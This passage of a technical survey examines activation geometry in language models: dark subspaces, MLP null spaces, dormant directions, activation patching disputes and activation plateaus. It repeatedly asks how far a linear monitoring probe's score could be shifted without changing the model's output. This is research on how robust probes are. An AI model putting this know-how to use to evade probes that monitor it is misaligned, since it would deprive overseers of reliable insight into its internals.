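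The researchers then tested whether the models used information from a passage in the prompt. One passage states that Gyanendra of Nepal played Crocodile Dundee, while the models have learned that it was Paul Hogan. In this test, the researchers shuffled the dark components among the positions of a single text, in layers 20 to 23. The table gives the share of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the passage's answer than to the learned one. For questions without a passage, it gives the share in which the correct answer was more probable.

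| Model | Test | Intact | Dark shuffled | Middle shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Passages, NQ-Swap | 88% | 22% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | Passages, ConflictQA | 98% | 54% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | Memory, three sets | 95–100% | 93–99% | 80–83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Passages, NQ-Swap | 83% | 65% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Passages, ConflictQA | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Memory, three sets | 95–100% | 94–100% | 95–100% |

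Ordinary tokens do use the dark subspace, at least in these models, and Qwen3 uses it heavily to copy from earlier text. This doesn't show in the average loss, presumably because few tokens in ordinary text depend on such copying. A monitored conversation may depend on it much more, since the model has to answer what the user wrote. There is therefore less room to hide something at ordinary tokens than the average loss suggests.

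The size of the effect depends on the size of the change. When Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled only the weakest 32 directions of Qwen3-8B in the same layers, the NQ-Swap figure fell from 88% to 76%, rather than to 22%. A linear probe depends on a single direction, so altering its score could require a far smaller change than any of these. The experiments did not measure such a change, and they do not rule it out.

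Kuleshova and colleagues also used the dark subspace to detect when a model makes claims its source text does not support. Their detector computes the share of an activation's length that lies in the dark subspace and treats a low share as a sign of unsupported claims. Used alone, this share correctly distinguished an unsupported response from a supported one in 61 to 77% of pairs, depending on the model and the task. The same calculation with random or middle directions did little better than chance. Like the detector of Hu and colleagues, this one uses only weak output directions, but those directions still affect the model's behavior. Enlarging the dark component in layers 20 to 23 made both models follow the source text more often, and shrinking it made them follow it less often. It would therefore be hard to change the detector's reading much without also changing what the model does.

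Any room to hide something from a probe is in the middle layers. In the last layer, the dark component makes up 58% of the vector's length in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 77% in Qwen3-8B, and it contributes 25% and 11% of the logits' length, respectively. Swaps in the last four layers badly damaged both models' predictions. Xu points out that Cancedda's measurements on Llama 2 fit this, because deleting the dark band after the final layers did more damage than deleting the same number of random directions.

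### Attention sinks in newer models

The first token is still a sink in many current models. According to *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), the first position attracts attention whatever token is there. One reason is that it can attend only to itself, so in the early layers its vector doesn't mix with those of other tokens. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that the sink in Qwen3 appeared at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others.

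Some developers have changed the attention mechanism so that heads no longer need a sink. GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, adds a learned number b to each head's softmax:

a_i = exp(x_i) / (Σ_j exp(x_j) + exp(b))

where x_i is the head's score for token i. If b is large, the weights on actual tokens add up to much less than 1, so the head can stay nearly silent. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this as eliminating the sink. In practice it may only weaken it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of the same technique in which the first token remained the dominant sink in some heads. The developers left it out of their final design.

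Gated attention goes further by multiplying each head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current activation. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite an experiment by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model. Gating cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation value from about 1,053 to about 94. A variant with one gate shared by all heads also reduced the large values, but left 30.1% of attention on the first token. Sun and colleagues likewise found that moving the normalization removes the huge activations but not the sinks.

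A sink therefore doesn't have to depend on a huge vector like the one in Llama 2, and a model may not need a sink at all. In a model without a sink, changing the first token's dark components might do much less harm, unless later layers use them for something else. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, uses gating in its full-attention layers. Rizwan and colleagues note that its developers have published benchmark scores but no measurements of its sinks.

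## The hidden layer of an MLP: disconnected and dormant directions in GPT-2

The hidden layer of an MLP contains directions with no effect at all. In GPT-2 Small, they make up three quarters of the layer's dimensions. By contrast, the weak directions of GPT-2's unembedding still affect the logits a little, and the weakest output directions of Llama 2 turned out to matter for attention. Experiments on the hidden-layer directions led to a dispute over what it means for a model to "use" a direction.

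### A null space of 2,304 dimensions

In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden values, and its second matrix, W_out, maps them to 768 numbers. The null space of W_out therefore has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues found that very few singular values of these matrices are close to zero, so the null space is hardly larger than that.

Since the hidden values affect the output only through W_out, a change within this null space doesn't alter the text, apart from rounding errors. This holds for a change of any size, because no normalization comes between the hidden layer and W_out.

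A probe that reads the hidden layer is very vulnerable to such changes. If its weights pointed in a random direction, three quarters of their squared length would on average lie in the null space. A change confined to the null space, which has no effect on the output, would then need to be only about 15% longer than the shortest change that lowers the probe's score by the same amount. For a random probe on the residual stream, a change confined to the 12 weak directions of GPT-2's unembedding, which make up 1/64 of the stream's dimensions, would need to be eight times as long as the shortest one.

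Two things limit this freedom. Changes in the null space never enter the residual stream, so they don't affect a probe that reads it. And only someone who can edit activations directly can change the null-space part of the hidden layer freely. The MLP computes its hidden values from the incoming residual stream vector, which also goes on to later layers, so a prompt that changes the null-space part will almost always also change something those layers can read.

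### How a patch can switch on a dormant direction

Makelov and colleagues encountered these directions through activation patching. In their example, an experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves an activation, and runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the new one. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation presumably carries information about the landmark's location.

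An experimenter can also patch a single direction. Let a_A and a_B be the activations on prompts A and B, and let v be a vector of length one. Patching from A into B along v replaces only the component along v:

a_B → a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v

This changes the output only if the two prompts differ along v and moving along v affects the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions, so a change in the output may not mean that the model stores the difference between the prompts along v and later reads it from there.

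One of them is causally disconnected, which means that setting the activation's component along it to any value leaves the output unchanged. Every direction in the null space of W_out is of this kind. The other is dormant: replacing its component with values from other normal inputs hardly affects the output, but some unusual value would change the output substantially. Take one direction of each kind, perpendicular to each other and of length one, and combine them:

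v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Suppose the two prompts differ by an amount d along the disconnected direction and not at all along the dormant one. Their difference along v is then d/√2, and the patch adds (d/√2) v to the activation. W_out removes the disconnected half of this vector and passes on the rest:

change in the MLP's output = (d/2) W_out v_dormant

So the patch uses variation along the disconnected direction, which doesn't affect the output, to move the activation along the dormant direction, where it is normally constant. Patching along either direction alone would have no effect, because W_out removes any change along the disconnected direction and the prompts' activations don't differ along the dormant one. An equal mix of the two directions has the largest effect.

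For example, suppose a network with three hidden units copies a number x into the first and third units and leaves the second at zero, so the hidden values are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. The table shows the effect of patching hidden values from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1.

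| Patch from x = 5 into x = 1 | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along the first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along the second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along the sum of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch has the same result as the patch along the third unit, although it leaves the third unit at 1. It also creates a combination of hidden values that no input to this network could produce.

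### The name-completion experiment

GPT-2 Small can complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced how it does this. At the last token, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream for whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 comes between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little.

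Makelov and colleagues searched for the position signal in the hidden layer of that MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as strongly as possible in the intended way. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names in the first sentence. A patch that replaces the position signal should make the model use the wrong position and output "John". The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that had not appeared in DAS training.

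Without a patch, the correct name's logit is on average about 3.3 higher than the other name's, which makes the correct name about 27 times as likely. The table gives the percentage by which each patch lowered this difference. At 100% the two names would be equally likely, and a negative number means that the patch increased the difference. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the patch made the wrong name more likely than the correct one.

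| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of MLP 8 | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part only | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
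| Its remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Replacing the whole hidden layer slightly helped the model, yet replacing one direction in it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues took out the null-space part, which has no effect on its own. The formula for the MLP's output explains how this is possible. If v_null and v_row are the two parts of v, the patch changes the output by

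[(a_A − a_B) · v_null + (a_A − a_B) · v_row] W_out v_row

The first term combines a difference measured in the null space with a movement outside it, and it vanishes when either part is missing.

The direction also largely matches the theory's prediction. Its null-space part has a length of about 0.65 and its row-space part about 0.75, close to an equal mix. Activations on the two name orders differed clearly along the null-space part and much less along the row-space part. Without a patch, the MLP added only a weak trace of the name order to the residual stream, but patching made it add a strong signal for the opposite order.

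Makelov and colleagues tested whether capturing what the MLP does takes more than one direction. They searched for 100 directions at once, and patching them lowered the logit difference by 62%. When they split each direction into its null-space and row-space parts and patched these as 200 separate directions, the reduction fell to 17%. In the residual stream, the same split made almost no difference (190% before and 200% after).

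Their most telling control used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output had the usual length. They kept the real MLP so that the model still worked, and added to its output the change that a patch caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction in the random MLP that lowered the logit difference even more than the one it had found in the real MLP. A random MLP can't have learned anything about names, so the direction's existence must depend mainly on the MLP's location between the heads that send the position signal and the heads that receive it.

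### The residual stream as a bottleneck

The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. The researchers also computed, without DAS, the direction in which a change most affects the copying heads' attention. Its cosine with the DAS direction was 0.78, while two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. Among the attention heads and MLPs they examined in layers 5 to 8, only the heads that send the position signal wrote different amounts along the DAS direction for the two name orders.

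Makelov and colleagues attribute the contrast to the residual stream's role as a bottleneck. Everything that earlier layers compute at a token position can reach later computations at that position only through this one vector, so patching it replaces the original position signal. Patching the MLP leaves that signal in the residual stream and adds a second, conflicting signal to it.

The residual stream also lacks the MLP's large null space. After layer 8, Makelov and colleagues found no direction that has no effect on any later component. The query matrices of the later attention heads, which help determine where those heads attend, together cover all 768 dimensions. The mean direction is an exception because LayerNorm removes it before these matrices apply. For the residual stream tests, the researchers therefore replaced the row space with the 192 dimensions that three copying heads use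 in their queries. A direction outside these 192 dimensions can still affect the output through other components, so the last row of the table isn't a true null-space result, unlike the 0% for the MLP.

### Changing facts in GPT-2 XL

The same effect appears when a patch changes which fact a model recalls. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls correctly, drawn from 8 relations. The two facts in a pair share a relation, such as location for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair and a range of layers, they used DAS to find a direction in the MLP's hidden layer and patched it at the last token of the subject's name.

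These patches often made the model give the other fact's answer. Removing the null-space part of the patched direction eliminated this effect, and replacing the whole hidden layer had a negligible effect. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the null-space part and about 0.4 with the row-space part, so most of the variation that the patch used was in directions that W_out removes.

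This may explain a puzzle about editing facts by changing a model's weights. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, adds a simple correction to one MLP's second matrix:

W_out → W_out + a bᵀ

The vector b determines which activations trigger the correction, and a is what the MLP then adds to its output. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits also work in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues proved that for any patch along one direction, some edit of this form has the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched token. Conversely, they found that for layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, an intervention along a single direction closely approximates a ROME edit. Without its null-space part, the intervention had almost no effect, always scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. An edit can therefore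 succeed by creating a new pathway through the MLP, so its success is not evidence that the MLP stored the fact.

### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect this to happen in many models and tasks. Suppose an early component writes a feature into the residual stream along a direction r, a later component reads it, and an MLP in between plays no part. If W_out has full rank, some hidden direction makes the MLP write along r. The MLP doesn't normally write there, so this direction is dormant. But the MLP still receives the feature in its input, and if its hidden values keep the information, some of it is likely to lie in the large null space of W_out. DAS can then combine a direction in that null space with the dormant one.

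The nonlinear function could destroy the information, so Makelov and colleagues tested in GPT-2 Small whether the hidden values keep it. They chose random directions in the residual stream and used linear regression to predict the component along each one from the hidden values of the next MLP. The regression explained 71% of the variance on average. In another test, they added or subtracted a random vector and trained a linear classifier on the hidden values to tell which they had done. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time when the vector was 10% as long as the residual stream vector, and 87% of the time when it was 1% as long.

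These tests used the whole hidden layer, so they do not measure how much of the information lies in the null space. Makelov and colleagues argue, partly from further experiments, that examples that are linearly separable in the hidden layer usually remain so after projection onto the null space. If so, the null space holds a rough copy of much of the information in the residual stream at that point, whether or not the MLP uses it. A probe trained on the hidden layer could easily rely on that copy, much as a birth-year probe in Llama 2 relies on directions the model does not use.

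### The reply: ordinary geometry

Makelov and colleagues call a patch that works this way an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but object to calling the result an illusion. Several of them had developed DAS. Geiger also co-authored the shorter version of the Makelov paper, published at ICLR in 2024. That version adds that the effect appears strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

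Their central argument is that a layer's activations will usually vary within the null space of the next matrix. As the input changes, the activations move over some surface within the full space, and nothing in training makes that surface perpendicular to the null space. A direction that matches how activations really vary will then have a null-space part, and may lose much of its effect if that part is removed. Wu and colleagues therefore agree that such directions will be common in MLPs, but they regard this as a fact about how networks represent information.

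They illustrate this with the three-unit network, whose third unit Makelov and colleagues treat as carrying the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and they split the third unit's direction (0, 0, 1) into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along only the row-space part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject a direction that both sides accept.

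The calculation leaves the row-space part at its length of about 0.45, but a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. According to a footnote in the reply, the code of Makelov and colleagues rescales both parts to length one, and this would make the loss even larger. The second claim is wrong, because with the rescaled vector (0, 0.89, 0.45) the output is 5 again and there is no loss.

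The disputed direction, the sum of the first and second units, also keeps its full effect after rescaling, so rescaling does not fix the test. Without rescaling it keeps 40%, twice as much as the accepted direction. The network's row space has only one dimension, so removing the null-space part of either direction leaves the same direction behind. The example proves that failing the test doesn't by itself make a direction spurious. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2, where the row space of W_out has 768 dimensions and the residual stream direction passed a similar test.

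### How large the effect is

Wu and colleagues also consider the measured effect in the MLP too small to count as a finding. They judge a direction by how often patching it produces the intended answer. Patching the MLP direction did so in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in their earlier study of how another model, Alpaca, solves a simple reasoning task. They object that the logit measure can make a trivial change look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name takes up the rest, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

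GPT-2 starts from a much larger logit difference, though. A fall of 46.7% from 3.3 lowers the odds in favor of the correct name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a considerable change even if the order of the two names rarely changes. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads send the position signal, so no single component should be expected to flip the answer, but three with an effect of this size would together. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same output, because the patch nearly always leaves the model preferring the same name but clearly changes the logits.

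The objection applies more strongly to the factual recall experiment. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model give one particular answer, and Wu and colleagues would expect many directions to do that. The experiment still shows that a patch can work through the null space of an MLP, but it can't show that the directions have any general meaning. The name-completion experiment doesn't have this weakness because it used new prompts for testing.

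Wu and colleagues repeated the name-completion experiment and got nearly the same numbers as Makelov and colleagues. Patching changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases in the residual stream after layer 8 and in 4% in the MLP's hidden layer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the MLP's activations carry hardly any information about the position of the names. This conclusion is too strong for probes, because patching measures which information later layers use, and a probe can also read information that they ignore. The activations that Makelov and colleagues plotted differ clearly between the two name orders along a direction in the null space. A linear probe on the hidden layer could therefore detect the name order there, even though this part of the activation doesn't affect the model's answer.

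Both sides accept that activations can carry information in directions that do not affect later layers. Wu and colleagues write that natural variation in activations "need not vanish in null directions", and Makelov and colleagues rely on the same fact to explain their results.

### Whether the MLP takes part

Whether the MLP takes part in the task is still in dispute. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the sum and the difference of the disconnected and dormant directions could be two genuine pathways whose effects normally cancel. Patching the whole layer would then change both and have no net effect, while patching only one would change the output. In the three-unit network, one can even choose new axes, without changing what the network computes, so that the disputed direction carries the signal and the other two are the disconnected and dormant ones.

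Makelov and colleagues prefer their own reading because exact cancellation in one MLP after another seems unlikely, and because a random MLP gives the same result. They also assume that MLPs and attention heads are separate units. To make the disputed direction the real one in GPT-2, new axes would have to mix the MLP's hidden values with the outputs of attention heads. There are good reasons to keep these separate, but doing so is a choice about how to describe the model that no patching experiment can settle.

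Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain the numbers without having to decide which pathways are genuine. Let Δ be the difference between two activations and g the gradient of the output, that is, the direction in which the output rises fastest. For small changes, replacing the whole activation changes the output by g · Δ. Patching along a direction u of length one changes it by

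(g · u)(u · Δ)

The effects of patching separately along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching along all of them at once. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the total only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction.

In the two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), so the inputs differ only along the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second. Replacing the whole activation does not change the output. Patching along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 changes it by ½, and patching along the other diagonal changes it by −½. Each diagonal again combines a disconnected direction, the first coordinate, with a dormant one, the second. The effects have opposite signs because the two patches move the activation in opposite directions along the second coordinate, where the inputs do not differ. The −½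 therefore does not come from a second pathway in the model, which counts against reading the MLP result as two real pathways that cancel.

When g and Δ are at an angle θ of less than 90 degrees, the best direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

This is about 1.2 at 45 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, directions found by DAS with its usual training objective had a larger effect than the whole activation in almost all tasks. In a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole activation did. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole activation, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess.

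The excess therefore comes largely from the search, which selects for a bigger effect. The same is true for Makelov and colleagues, who searched for the direction with the greatest effect on the logits. Even the residual stream direction they consider faithful lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. The search can exaggerate the effect even at a bottleneck, where the model's own signal can't go around the patch.

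### Why blind movement is risky

Dormant directions are a hazard for anyone who wants to change an activation without changing the text, because on normal inputs they look just like directions that never affect the output. In the three-unit network with input 1, suppose a probe reads the first unit and someone wants to raise that unit by 3. A move exactly along the first unit leaves the output at 1, but a move that is off by 10 degrees toward the second unit raises that unit from 0 to 0.52 and the output from 1 to 2.04. No amount of normal data would reveal this risk, because the second unit is 0 for every input.

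Someone with access to an MLP's weights can compute the null space of W_out and keep any change to the hidden activations inside it. Without the weights, a random change to GPT-2 Small's hidden layer would have on average a quarter of its squared length outside the null space. In the residual stream, no single matrix determines how a change affects later layers, so even someone who knows all the weights has to find out by experiment.

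This problem is common in experiments that edit activations. Grant and colleagues found that many common methods, not only patches along learned directions, produce activations unlike those the model computes on its own. They class movement in a null space as harmless, and call a change "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway. The two are hard to tell apart because a pernicious change can still produce the output the experimenter hoped for. To test methods for detecting such changes, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds to a real model pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts. The researchers then know which interventions work through the wrong mechanism and can score detectors on how well they identify them.

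A direction can also strongly affect the output without representing the concept researchers intended. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a DAS search in three language models judging whether arithmetic statements were correct. The search found a subspace that seemed to represent whether a statement was true, since changing it could correct the models' wrong judgments. On new examples, however, a probe for the truth of the statement did no better than chance, while a probe for the model's own judgment was right every time, so the subspace held the answer the model was about to give. When the models reasoned step by step, they reached better answers without going through this subspace.

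For a probe, this is the reverse of the problem with the MLP's null space, where correct information about the order of the names has no effect on the output. A probe whose direction was chosen for its strong effect on the output would avoid the null space, but it might detect only the answer the model is about to give.

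## Small changes that later layers damp out, measured in six models

In the hidden layer of GPT-2's MLPs, a change inside the null space of the next matrix has no effect on that matrix's output. In the residual stream, almost any change reaches later layers, but they may shrink it until little of it is left at the output. Around a typical activation, the output hardly responds to small changes, then responds sharply once a change passes a certain size. The region where it hardly responds is called an activation plateau. Within this region, a probe's score can be altered somewhat with little effect on the output, but how much depends on the direction of the change.

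### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported this damping in GPT-2 Small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They ran the model on ten-token pieces of web text and took the residual stream vector at the last token after the first layer. They rotated this vector toward random directions, keeping its length constant, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by 68% of its length.

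For comparison, they started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the same kind of rotation changed the probabilities almost at once. The plateau is therefore specific to activations that the model actually computes, not a general property of that part of the space. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tried more realistic artificial activations, built from sparse autoencoder directions. Their plateaus were still less pronounced than those around real activations, so an activation assembled from parts may leave less room for further changes that don't affect the output.

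Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved step by step from one real activation to another in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The model's final vector stayed close to the first prompt's at first, changed abruptly somewhere in the middle, and then stayed close to the second prompt's. Between prompts with nearly the same meaning, it changed at a steady rate.

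Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Untrained models showed almost no jump, so plateaus develop through training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although a later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

### How a stack of layers flattens a change

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They moved between pairs of activations and recorded the result at every later layer. The plateaus formed gradually, with each layer making the flat parts flatter and the jump steeper. Freezing the outputs of all the MLPs at their averages removed the plateaus, but freezing the attention outputs had little effect. A version of the model without LayerNorm had nearly the same plateaus.

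A toy calculation shows how many mild steps can add up to a sharp jump. Let x be the position between two activations, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and suppose that each layer replaces x with

3x² − 2x³

This function leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged and moves every other value between 0 and 1 toward the nearer end. After three layers, a change from 0 to 0.2 shrinks to 0.003. But 0.4 becomes 0.20 and 0.6 becomes 0.80, so the gap between them triples. The process that hides small changes near 0 and 1 therefore also makes the model very sensitive near the boundary at ½.

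The damping also makes the probe's layer important, because a probe at the layer where someone changes the activations reads the full change, but a probe several layers later reads only what remains of it.

### The flawed comparison between directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also asked whether an activation leaves the plateau sooner when moved in some directions than in others. They compared moves toward another real activation with moves toward a random vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moves toward real activations changed the output sooner, which seemed to show that the model is especially sensitive to meaningful directions.

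Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation x to a target t is t − x, so a step along it adds some of t and removes some of x. Removing some of x tends to have a large effect. They therefore used the difference between two other activations, t₁ − t₂, which doesn't involve x. They tested this in layer 6 on about 2 million tokens.

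Moves that subtracted the original activation, x, changed the output more than moves that did not. With the corrected directions, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between random vectors of matching covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the result on sensitive directions. Subtracting x may not explain the whole result, because the post reports the same contrast for rotated activations, and rotating by a given angle removes the same amount of the original activation whatever the target. The plateaus don't depend on this comparison.

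The correction also changed the results for sparse autoencoders. Their directions all affected the output more than uniformly random directions did. Compared with the stricter baseline, some had a larger effect and some a smaller one, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many directions it used per activation. So a model can seem sensitive to a direction merely because the baseline uses directions in which activations hardly ever vary.

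### Measuring where the plateau ends

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked a different question: is the model more sensitive to certain directions than to mixtures of them? They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and changed the residual stream at layer 2, at the last token of a five-token text. To rotate an activation a by an angle α toward a direction d, they replaced it with

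cos α · a + sin α · |a| · d

where d has length one and is perpendicular to a. This keeps the length the same. They then ran the rest of the model and measured how far the vector at the second-to-last layer had moved from its normal position, taking the median over 30 texts.

As the angle grows, this response stays low at first and then rises. The researchers called the angle at which it crossed a threshold the plateau-breaking angle. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the lower of the two directions' maximum responses. The late-layer vector has therefore already moved considerably by the plateau-breaking angle, so the range of changes that would go unnoticed is smaller than the angle suggests.

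Some of the directions were contrastive, meaning each was the difference between the average activations on two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. The researchers built 33 of these, for 14 concepts (including wealth, honesty and refusal), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. They used the 318 pairs whose directions were close to perpendicular. The other directions were the 33 most active in a sparse autoencoder, and those found by MELBO, a method that searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers.

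The three controls were uniformly random directions, the main directions along which activations vary (PCA directions), and averages of differences between randomly paired activations. The averaged differences were the strictest control because they were built like contrastive directions but without a shared concept.

### What the exponent means

For each pair, the researchers measured the plateau-breaking angle along the first direction, along the second, and along a range of mixtures. They then fitted the curve

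(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles along the two directions alone, and α is the angle for a mixture of the two. The mixing angle φ runs from 0 degrees (only the first direction) to 90 degrees (only the second). The fit determines the exponent p.

If p is 2, mixing two directions has no effect beyond their separate sensitivities. When both break the plateau at the same angle, every mixture of them does too, and neither direction is privileged. If p is above 2, a mixture has to go further before the model responds. If p is infinite, each direction has its own threshold, and the model responds only when movement along one of the directions crosses that direction's threshold.

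For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula becomes

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁

The last column of the table applies this to a made-up case in which each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. If p were infinite, the mixture would break it at 45 degrees.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval | Equal mixture breaks at |
|---|---|---|---|
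| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 32.1° |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 31.4° |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 31.1° |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 30.3° |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 30.2° |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 30.2° |

Candidate directions differ clearly from controls, but the advantage over a mixture of two is only about two degrees in this example. As the researchers turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

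They repeated the contrastive experiment in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. They also varied the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts and the measure of the response, including one based on next-token probabilities. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. They tested the autoencoder directions only in Gemma.

The exponent describes mixtures and doesn't measure a direction's overall sensitivity, which varies far more. Measured using next-token probabilities, the model's response was up to about 70 times larger for the most responsive directions than for the least responsive. For the wealth and gender directions, the response exceeded a uniformly random baseline at every angle in at least 63% of the texts, but Lee and Heimersheim had found this kind of baseline too easy to beat.

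### Error correction and other explanations

The experiment grew out of a theory about how models store information. A feature is a property that a model represents, such as the language of a text. Many researchers assume that models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. Each active feature then produces a small false signal along many other features' directions. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network computing with such features must suppress these false signals while letting real ones through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

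With an exponent of 2, the response would depend on a single matrix with at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the residual stream has dimensions. Such a matrix can't favor a larger number of feature directions over all their mixtures. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

The researchers checked the method on a small artificial network with 1,024 neurons and up to 16,384 known features. The true feature directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, close to those of contrastive directions in real models. The exponents measured in real models may therefore be too low, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. But the network differs so much from a language model that the researchers put little weight on the exact numbers.

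Plateaus could also have other causes. A reader named Lawrence commented on the 2024 post that its results would follow even without superposition, as long as the model works correctly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed necessary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that training may make models robust, or that activations may lie near a curved surface to which later layers return them. Their search for directions with a high exponent also found some that did not behave like features, so a high exponent alone doesn't identify a feature.

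### How much room this leaves around a probe

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested no probes, so any conclusion about probes is an inference from their results. The inference is fairly direct, because one of the simplest linear probes uses the difference between two average activations as its weight vector. Their contrastive directions for honesty and refusal are differences of this kind, so they could serve as probes unchanged.

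If a probe's weight vector w has length one and is perpendicular to the activation a, rotating the activation toward w by an angle α changes the probe's score by |a| · sin α. As an example with invented angles, suppose the activation has length 100, and the output starts to respond at 20 degrees toward a meaningful direction but not until 40 degrees toward another. The score of a probe aligned with the meaningful direction can then change by 34 before the output responds, and the score of a probe aligned with the other can change by 64. A probe aligned with a meaningful direction should therefore allow a smaller score change before the output responds than one that is not.

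If a probe's weights are spread over many features, activations might be able to move further along its direction with little effect on the output. If the fitted formula, with an exponent of 2.42, held for an equal mixture of 100 equally sensitive directions, a change along the mixture would have to be about 1.5 times as large as a change along a single direction to have the same effect. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only pairs of directions.

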